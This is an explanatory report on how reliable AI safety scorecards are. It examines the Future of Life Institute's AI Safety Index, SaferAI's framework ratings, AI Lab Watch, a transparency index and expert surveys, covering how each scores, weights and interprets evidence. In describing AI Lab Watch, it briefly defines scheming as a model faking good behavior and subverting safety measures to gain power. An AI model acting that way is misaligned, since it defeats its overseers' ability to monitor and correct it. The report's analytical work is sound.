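# The reliability of expert scorecards for AI safety practices and interventions

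## What is an AI safety scorecard, and what would make it reliable?

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of ratings on several criteria related to the risks of artificial intelligence. Its makers usually combine the ratings into one grade, percentage or rank. Experts supply most of the ratings, because few of the things that matter in AI safety have a ready numerical measure. Some scorecards grade companies on how they handle risk, while others rate techniques, policies or research areas on how much they would help.

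A widely reported example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

A reader can infer fairly little from Anthropic's C+ alone. It stands for an average of 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, from seven experts who read a file of mostly public evidence on each company. A reader can conclude that these experts, given that file, thought Anthropic's documented practices mediocre on average, and better than those of the other eight companies. The grade does not establish that Anthropic's models are the least likely to cause harm, since only one of the index's six domains deals mainly with how the companies' products behave.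 Nor does it establish that seven other experts would have given the same grade. The journalist Krishan (2026) made a larger inference in an opening line of *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, which turned the top grade into "the safest AI company in the world."

### Practices and interventions

A company scorecard mostly measures whether a company follows a safety practice, which is a separate question from whether the practice helps. For instance, one criterion in the index is whether outside experts get meaningful access to test a model before its release. A rater can largely settle that from documents that show who tested the model, when, with what access, and who paid.

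An intervention is anything people propose or use to reduce risk from AI, whether a technique, a company practice, a policy or a line of research. One example is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. To rate interpretability, an expert has to estimate how likely the research is to succeed and how much risk it would remove if it did. Much of the evidence needed to settle these estimates does not exist yet.

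Company grades combine the two questions. The index credits companies for publishing safety research, including interpretability research. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer on the same panel argued that interpretability is inadequate as a primary safety strategy because "detection is not prevention." If that reviewer is right, a company can earn marks for diligent work that does little to lower risk. Graders who credit a company for external testing, or any other practice on the list, are also judging, usually without saying so, that the practice is worth having.

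### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

Statisticians have long built scorecards like these, mainly to compare countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's research center, sets out ten steps for combining many measures into one index. Five steps are enough to describe how an AI safety score is made: choosing the criteria, gathering evidence, rating it, combining the ratings and publishing the result.

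The handbook has no separate step for rating. A country index usually starts from existing numbers, such as patents per person or average years of schooling. In AI safety, a person or an AI model must first turn a set of documents into a number, which adds a source of error that many country rankings don't have.

A scorecard with poorly chosen criteria measures the wrong thing, either by leaving out something that matters or by counting something that does not. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* tells builders that defining the concept and its indicators may take up to two thirds of their time. AI safety scorecards tend to leave out things for which evidence is scarce. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because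 companies rarely disclose it. This is a significant gap because a thief who had the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

The evidence that a scorecard's makers gather may be incomplete or slanted, because companies control most of what outsiders know about them. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that does careful work without disclosing it will look much like one that does none. The institute tries to fill gaps with a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned in 2026. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission recommends having data for at least 65 percent of cases on each indicator. Five of nine is 56 percent, so any criterion based only on the questionnaire would fall short.

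Two raters may also score the same evidence differently, and one rater may score it differently on another day. On the index's whistleblowing criteria, for example, the panel had almost no information about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate," while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. The lack of reports may mean that no employee had a complaint or that none dared to make one, and a rater can't tell which.

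Combining ratings into one grade can hide a serious weakness. The usual method is to average them, which lets strength in one area offset failure in another. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The C+ is a poor summary for a reader who thinks openness can't make up for the lack of a plan to control such systems. The OECD says that composite scores can disguise failings, and it describes an ongoing dispute over whether to combine indicators at all. Opponents consider the weights arbitrary and would keep the indicators separate. Supporters argue that a single score attracts media interest and, through it, policymakers' attention. They are probably right that a single grade for an AI company attracts attention, but the domain grades are more informative.

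Published scorecards can contain errors and suggest more precision than their scores have. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table of grades and a C+ in the text, for the same score of 2.28. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud ranked fifth and sixth with scores of 0.88 and 0.87. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. If one reviewer had graded Alibaba Cloud a full letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.02, which would have moved it ahead of Z.ai. The European Commission advises publishing scores and ranks with confidence intervals so that readers can see which differences are too small to mean anything, but the index's table of results doesn't include them.

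### Reliability, validity and predictive validity

Reliability is how much a score would stay the same with different raters, on another occasion, or under an equally reasonable method. Validity is how well the score measures what its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is a narrower term for how well the score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome.

A scorecard can be highly reliable without being valid. In an invented example, a scorecard rates ten AI companies on a single criterion, whether the company publishes its safety policy as a PDF file. Two raters independently check the companies' websites and find PDFs at the same six companies. Their agreement rate, the share of items to which they independently gave the same score, is 100 percent, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, is at its maximum of 1. They get the same result when they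 repeat the exercise a month later, so the scorecard is highly reliable. But a file format has nothing to do with harm, so the score has no validity as a measure of safety. Over the next two years, an independent group counts serious incidents and finds an average of two per company both among the six with PDFs and among the four without, so the score has no predictive validity either.

Suppose instead that the companies with PDFs had half as many incidents, because those that could afford a tidy website could also afford more safety engineers. The score would forecast harm without measuring safety practice, and the forecast would fail once companies learned that a PDF raises their grade. A scorecard may also measure real practices accurately but fail to forecast harm, if serious harm is too rare to count or the practices do not work.

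Reliability still matters, because it puts a ceiling on prediction. Classical test theory, the standard mathematical treatment, splits an observed score X into a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

The correlation between the score and any separately measured outcome therefore cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, the correlation can be at most 0.7, however well the makers chose their criteria. A reliability of 1 removes this limit but does not guarantee any correlation, as the PDF example shows.

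That formula covers only random error. An error that pushes every rater in the same direction does not reduce their agreement. The index's reviewers all use evidence sheets prepared by the institute's staff, so a mistake in a sheet could lower seven grades at once. A shared outlook may have a similar effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Agreement within such a panel is weak evidence that those concerns are justified, though they may well be.

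A score can change without the scorecard being unreliable. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F between December 2025 and July 2026. Over the same months, the institute added two criteria, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI stopped returning the questionnaire. The fall may reflect both worse conduct and changes in measurement. Outsiders cannot determine how much each contributed because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

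According to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of AERA, APA and NCME, it is a mistake to call a test valid without specifying how its results will be interpreted and used. Anthropic's C+ might be a sound summary of what the company has disclosed but a poor guide to whose model will cause the next serious incident. How much a wrong grade matters therefore depends on who is using it and for what.

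### Who uses the scores

Journalists are the most visible users of scorecards. The Future of Life Institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature among the outlets that covered its December 2025 edition. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, introduced the July 2026 edition by reporting that Anthropic ranked first and that the industry failed on "existential" threats. Some reporters look beyond the overall grade, as Fortune (2025) did when it drew attention to the row of Ds and Fs for existential safety. But many readers will see only a rank in a headline, and a wrong rank is hard to correct once it has been published.

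Investors have money at stake in how companies oversee AI. Makinde and Lee (2026), in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argue that companies without proper oversight of AI expose themselves to legal, operational and reputational trouble. They counted about 55 AI-related shareholder proposals in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025, many of them demands for more disclosure or for studies of risk. Investors who cannot inspect a company from inside have reason to want an easier substitute, such as a grade. If the grade is wrong, they could put pressure on the wrong company or feel reassured when they ought to worry.

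News coverage can also misreport the grade. On December 3, 2025, Jain (2025) reported on the investor site Stocktwits that OpenAI had a C and Google DeepMind a C- in the new edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Those grades were from the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the December edition, the two companies had a C+ and a C.

The Future of Life Institute wants its scorecard to help policymakers and the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments." This stated aim does not show that any vote has depended on a grade, but if one did, an error could last for years. A legislator who took a high grade as proof that voluntary measures suffice might leave a real danger unregulated, and a law that copied a poor criterion would require every company to meet it. The OECD also warns that people may misuse a composite score to support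 a policy they already favor.

Ratings of interventions matter more to funders than grades of companies, because a foundation or government agency with a fixed budget has to choose between, say, interpretability and better external testing. If experts underrate a promising technique, their mistake is harder to discover than if they overrate one, because the underrated technique may never get the money to be tested.

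Companies read the scores, as the institute intends, since it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions." The institute's website also advises each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort." Following this advice improves safety if the criterion tracks real risk, but otherwise it only raises the grade. A company may also reject the standard. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. If Mistral is right, its F partly reflects its business model, and pressure to raise the grade would push the company to abandon that business model whether or not doing so made anyone safer.

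## How are companies' safety practices graded?

Since 2025, four scorecards have graded AI companies' practices in detail. They differ most in how much judgment they leave to the rater. In the *AI Safety Index*, an expert reads a long file on a company and gives it one letter grade for a whole area of its conduct. Another scorecard consists of a hundred separate yes-or-no questions about each company.

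### One letter for a whole domain

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* based on how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and whether they were still investing in more capable models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research.

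Staff then collected evidence on 37 criteria, which the institute calls indicators, in six domains. They drew on companies' own documents, results from outside safety tests, news reports and a 35-question survey. On June 3 they stopped collecting evidence and sent it to the seven reviewers.

Each indicator in this index is a set of facts about the nine companies and is not scored separately. One indicator covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The entry on biological and chemical risk for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test, including trials by nine experts in biology and two in chemistry, while the entry for DeepSeek's V4 reads "Not Mentioned."

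Reviewers grade only the domains close to their expertise, and the institute does not give the number of reviewers per domain in its description of the method. Each reviewer decides which indicators matter within a domain. One might base a risk-assessment grade mostly on external testing, while another cares more about whether the company pays outsiders to report flaws. The grading scale uses absolute standards, so all the companies could in principle get the same grade.

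The institute publishes only the average of the reviewers' grades, so readers can't tell whether a C in one domain means that every reviewer chose a C or that the reviewers split evenly between As and Fs. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

These are the grades for Summer 2026:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
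|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
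| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades in the table round the scores down. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) although its score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Companies with the same letter can also differ in quality. Three have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads that domain, with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers.

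Existential safety was the weakest domain, with six Fs. The three leading companies scored higher than the rest because of their research record and their support for outside researchers, but reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at these companies. Meta did at least as well as Alibaba Cloud in every domain except current harms, where Meta got a D- and Alibaba Cloud a C-. Alibaba's models had performed better than expected on safety benchmarks, while one reviewer criticized Meta for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

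### Scoring one criterion at a time

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. It divides each rating into much smaller judgments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 scores. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

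One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from chemical or biological weapons. A rater reads the company's framework and picks one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework does not mention the matter, 25 percent means it gives a partial treatment with few details, and 100 percent means it meets the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that commits to it. Stelling and colleagues concede that, even with these descriptions, the boundary between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp and reasonable raters could disagree.

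One researcher gave the first scores for three of the scorecard's four parts, which cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks. A second researcher scored the fourth part, governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Two more people then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The review probably caught many slips, but because the reviewers were checking existing scores, their agreement is weak evidence that a fresh rater would have given the same ones.

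Each part counts for a quarter of the overall score, while the criteria inside it have very unequal weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet with SaferAI's ratings from July 2025, lists the weights at each level. Risk identification has 25 percent of the total. The classification of known risks has 40 percent of that, and half of this share goes to whether the company covers the risks described in the research literature:

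0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05

This criterion alone decides 5 percent of the overall score. Another asks whether outside testers have the right expertise to find hazards that the company has not yet thought of. It lies one level deeper:

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.005

It therefore decides about half a percent, a tenth as much.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, at 24 percent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores, since they were comparing a young industry with others that have managed risk for decades. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it matched the top score on each criterion, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

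G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The paper discloses this in a footnote. There is no evidence of favoritism, but a framework may well score higher when the people who set the grading criteria have worked on it.

The scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 8-to-34-percent range comes from an earlier round.

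A scorecard of this kind takes a team. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions about some 100 pages of policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, worked alone and covered a wider range of practices on a website, AI Lab Watch (2025). The site groups its criteria into seven weighted categories: risk assessment (27 percent), preventing scheming (21 percent), contributions to safety research (14 percent), preventing misuse (12 percent), preparing for extreme security threats (12 percent), sharing information about risks (8 percent) and planning (6 percent). Scheming is when a model fakes good behavior and subverts safety measures to gain power.

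On July 13, 2025, Anthropic led with 27 percent. Its category scores, in the same order, combine as follows:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 ≈ 27

More than three-quarters of this total comes from risk assessment and safety research. Google DeepMind had 21 percent and OpenAI 17 percent, while none of the other four companies exceeded 5 percent. Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its current importance for safety and by how much can be learned about it from the available criteria, so a vital category with poor evidence can get a modest weight. The site describes both the scores and the weights as "largely judgment calls."

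When the scorecard came out, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers." One commenter asked why the site then displayed so many of them. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and "convey a lot of real info" that more conservative alternatives would not. Someone who had worked on the site's design added that the numbers show readers where the interesting material is. Another reader called it silly to give "a score based on guesswork" and asked what 100 percent or 37 percent was supposed to mean.

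The defense works for large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic's 44 percent on risk assessment and Meta's 1 percent, which is worth looking into. It works less well for small ones. Google DeepMind has 5 percent on extreme security and Anthropic has 3 percent, but one person set both figures by judgment, so a reader can conclude little from the difference. The scorecard is also out of date. The Future of Life Institute gives September 15, 2025 as the date of the scorecard's latest update, so it misses the models and policies companies have released since.

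### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) leaves raters much less room for judgment. It scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large, general-purpose models on which they build chatbots and other products. Some of the 100 indicators bear directly on safety, such as whether a company discloses its tests of a model's risks, its defenses against theft of the model, or its policy for protecting whistleblowers. Others, such as the amount of water used in training, have little to do with safety. A company gets one point for each disclosure that meets the indicator's definition, so all indicators count equally and the maximum score is 100.

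Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent each company its provisional scores and invited it to respond.

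IBM got 95 points, the highest score in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since the team wrote 55 new indicators, made some old ones stricter and kept only nine unchanged. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for a vague list of what its model can do. It now has to name the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

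Yes-or-no questions give raters less to disagree about, but they capture less detail. A disclosure that barely meets the definition earns the same point as an excellent one. A company can also score well by being open about poor practice. For example, it gets the point for disclosing its energy use however much energy it uses. This suits the index's purpose, since Wan and colleagues set out to measure transparency, but it means that IBM's 95 is not a safety score.

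The main differences between the four designs are these:

| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents, benchmarks, news reports and a company survey | Published safety frameworks only | Public information about companies' actions | Companies' own reports, or public documents if a company sent none |
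| Raters | Seven experts, not all on every domain | Two scorers for different parts, then two reviewers | One person | Two independent scorers for every indicator |
| Scale | Letters from A+ to F | Seven points from 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | Yes or no, for a total out of 100 |
| Weights | None fixed within a domain; the six domains count equally | Fixed for each criterion; the four parts count equally | Set by the author for categories and criteria | Equal for all indicators |
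| What readers can see | Evidence, average grades and selected comments | Every score, with quotations and reasons | Scores, weights and notes | Final scores and the reports behind them |

A reader who doubts one of SaferAI's scores can look up the quoted passage, read the reasoning and score it again. Readers of the *AI Safety Index* can examine the evidence the panel saw, but they cannot match a grade to the person who gave it or to that person's reasons.

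### Silence and bad practice look alike

All four scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose. The "Not Mentioned" beside DeepSeek's V4 may mean that the company never tested the model for dangerous capabilities, or that it did and didn't publish the results. Either way, the panel had little to assess, and DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment.

Scorecard makers differ in how they treat companies that do not provide information. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework, but it has not yet done so. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it an F for safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework, so their ranking omits Mistral and five others that broke the same promise. Cohere, which had kept its promise, ranked last. Wan and colleagues scored Mistral even though it had not sent them a report, because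 they considered it important to the industry. They left out ten other companies that had declined or ignored their request, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

A company can also lose credit for a practice by describing it somewhere other than its current framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behavior without a fixed list of things to try. Anthropic described such work in a 2022 publication, but if its current framework does not mention it, raters cannot tell whether the company still does it or ran it once as an experiment. They therefore count only what is in the framework, which also stops large companies from gaining an advantage just because they publish more.

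Raters sometimes miss public information. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for evidence alongside the human team. For the average company, the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the humans found information the agent had missed on 8. People had to check the agent's findings, because some only looked relevant, and the team added the useful ones to its reports before scoring. A team that relied only on human searchers would have recorded some of this public information as undisclosed.

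Companies that engage with the raters tend to do better. In the transparency index, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each after they saw their provisional scores. The average score then rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Few companies can change how they build models in the weeks this took, so most of the gain probably came from better descriptions of existing practice. That is a real improvement in transparency, since the public now knows more. In a safety scorecard, the same gain could make a company look safer when only its disclosures had changed. The *AI Safety Index* has some of this problem, because returning the institute's survey is one of its 37 indicators. A company that ignores the survey loses credit for that and may lose more on any practice it has described nowhere else.

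Grading companies on what they disclose can also make their practices look better than they are. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its model evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues rate the written commitment and cannot lower the score when a company ignores it. They also do not judge whether a promised measure is any good. A company gets credit for naming the level of capability at which it will add safeguards, even if a model could become dangerous before reaching it.

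Some evidence comes from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute uses benchmarks run by universities and nonprofits, and its reviewers consider lawsuits and investigative journalism. For example, reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticizing the company, even though its written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable. Using lawsuits and journalism as evidence probably favors obscure companies, since reporters and plaintiffs focus more on famous ones.

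Whether a company should score low for publishing nothing about a practice depends on what the reader wants to know. Stelling and colleagues argue that they chose practices which companies ought to document in public, so a low score means that the company's framework, as written, describes inadequate risk management. This is a good argument for a regulator or an investor who has only the documents to go on. It is much weaker for someone who wants to know which company's models are least likely to cause harm, because a missing document doesn't show whether the company follows the practice. Gaps are hard to interpret for Chinese companies, which the Future of Life Institute suggests may publish few voluntary commitments partly because their government relies more on binding rules and official standards. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules and standards so that they would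 not read every gap as neglect.

New laws may reduce the problem. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This should give graders more information and make it more expensive for companies to break their promises. However, telling a careful but secretive company from a careless one takes an independent audit of its internal practices. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires such audits.

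## How do experts rate safety techniques and policies?

Those who grade AI companies give credit for practices such as outside testing because they believe these practices reduce risk. Other researchers have surveyed experts about that belief directly, asking them to rate practices, policies and areas of research. In the earliest survey described here, experts approved of almost everything. Answers varied more in later surveys that asked about laws or budgets or limited the number of choices, but those surveys also asked different people.

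### Fifty practices and very little disagreement

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on what "AGI labs", including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, should do to reduce risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 people invited, mainly from these labs, universities, think tanks and nonprofits, 51 (55.4 percent) responded.

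Each respondent saw up to 50 statements, such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." The scale ran from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), with a separate "I don't know" option. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 percent for seven practices, including outside audits, risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities. Only one practice, notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, lacked majority support. About 42 percent agreed that labs should do this, 13 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

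The survey dates from spring 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Even for its time, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, about 45 each, in a median of 11 minutes. That is roughly 15 seconds per statement, which is hardly enough time to weigh a policy rather than just react to it.

The wording also made it easy to agree, because several statements assume that the difficult judgments have already been made. Labs should set "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Specific restrictions got less support. The general statement about restrictions averaged 1.8, while releasing models in stages averaged 1.3. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract framing raised agreement, but call this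 "a feature, not a bug," because broad support for an idea gives others a basis for working out the details. That defense is fair as long as readers don't treat support for an idea as support for a particular version of it.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two reviewers assess the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated it highly, and disclose that the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. The *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* quotes one reviewer's complaint that the statements "mostly capture agreement in principle." The reviewer asked whether respondents would still support outside audits that significantly delayed product releases. Respondents did not have to answer that question, which a company may face when it commissions an audit.

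In the abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first reviewer also suspected that the sample contained too many people who already favored strict safety norms. Schuett and colleagues concede much of this. They chose whom to invite and think they probably favored experts they knew. An expert who considers AGI a distraction was unlikely to be invited.

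Another Unjournal criticism is that the researchers took some of the statements from what labs were already doing or planning to do, so lab employees may have been endorsing their own employers' practices. The results are partly consistent with this. The 25 respondents from AGI labs had a higher average agreement (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). Yet they were less supportive than academics of notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5), and less supportive than other respondents of pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.4 against 1.9). Neither of these two differences was statistically significant, and, in contrast to them, lab employees were more supportive than others of letting rival labs inspect their models.

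The Unjournal evaluation also challenges the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. The objection holds for the ratings, since experts' approval of a chief risk officer, for example, does not show that labs lack one. Schuett and colleagues inferred the gap in labs' risk management separately, from public information.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about more specific statements. It used the same five-point scale for 98 statements about thresholds, the points at which a developer must take extra precautions. Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 (43.8 percent) took part. They largely agreed on principles, for example that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds, but split over how to set them, how many to have and what role to give to the amount of computing power used in training.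 This supports the idea that abstract wording inflates agreement, but it is not a clean test, because the respondents and the subject also differed between the two surveys. The researchers add that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and may have implied that they were.

### Effective, feasible and required by law

In another survey, from 2024, 76 experts rated how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk from general-purpose AI. The risks involved critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts could mark a measure as not feasible, and they also chose the combination of measures they would prefer.

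Experts considered a broad range of measures both effective and technically feasible. Three stood out, with agreement above 60 percent for all four risks: sharing safety incident reports and security information, pre-release outside audits of models, and pre-release risk assessments. The last two were also among the favorites in 2023.

It is a little surprising that experts rated the same measures highly against such different dangers. An audit for bias in hiring decisions has little in common with one that checks whether an AI system helps with biological weapons. Audits may be that versatile, or the word "audit" may be broad enough that each expert imagined one suited to the risk at hand.

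The "not feasible" option is useful because a low score on an ordinary scale could mean either that a measure would not help or that nobody could carry it out. The option is still limited, because a measure can be technically feasible but have no chance of becoming law.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their views. In early 2025, 24 US-based experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The panel was unsure about most categories on both counts, and by the end it had become more skeptical that most of them were feasible. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards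 and government restrictions on who may do what were among the least promising.

Outside audits had 98 percent support in one survey, while mandatory audits ranked near the bottom of another. These results are compatible because an expert can want AI companies to commission audits and still doubt that a legal requirement would be wise or could pass. The panels also had different members, which may explain part of the difference. A legislator who cited the 98 percent figure to support an audit mandate would be misusing it.

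Feasibility also depends on which government the rater has in mind. The panel thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggest that progress may come from the states instead. Illinois has since passed a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers.

### Research areas with three or four raters

Funders of technical research need narrower categories than "alignment" or "audits." In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 took part, about one in ten. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them by scoring their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

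The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

These are some of the results, with the number of raters in parentheses:

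| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
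| Analyzing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| Studying how training algorithms search for a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

The answers vary much more than those from 2023, so experts distinguish between interventions when the question specifies a standard of harm and a budget. However, each area received only about five assessments on average (546 from 53 respondents, across 105 areas). Forecasting new capabilities came first in the final ranking, which multiplied the two averages, but its perfect score for importance came from only three people. If a fourth had chosen 3, the average would have dropped from 5.00 to 4.50. The result for detecting hidden capabilities is more reliable, since 16 people rated it and they mostly agreed. O'Brien and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as directional.

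The researchers left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Auditing research was one of them, so the ranking omits a kind of intervention that came near the top in 2023 and 2024. A funder who saw only the ranking might think the experts had rated auditing research poorly, when hardly any had rated it.

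The ratings also depend on how the researchers divided up the field. Interpretability scores well when the item is checking and applying its methods, but much less well when the item is analyzing features and circuits, the parts of a model that seem to represent concepts or carry out particular operations. A reader could therefore cite one row to show that experts rate interpretability highly and another to show that they don't. The seven people who rated the importance of analyzing features and circuits also disagreed sharply.

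Some low scores reflect the terms of the question, which asked respondents to judge only what $10 million could do in two years. Controlling access to model weights, for example, got one of the highest scores for importance and one of the lowest for tractability, but the low score does not make it a bad investment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger and longer programs, which a government could fund more easily than a small foundation.

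### What a rating leaves out

The most obvious omission is cost. Respondents in 2023 could support a practice without giving anything up. The $10 million in the 2025 survey sets a budget for research but does not cover the expense of using the result. A monitoring tool might be cheap to develop but expensive to run on every action an AI agent takes.

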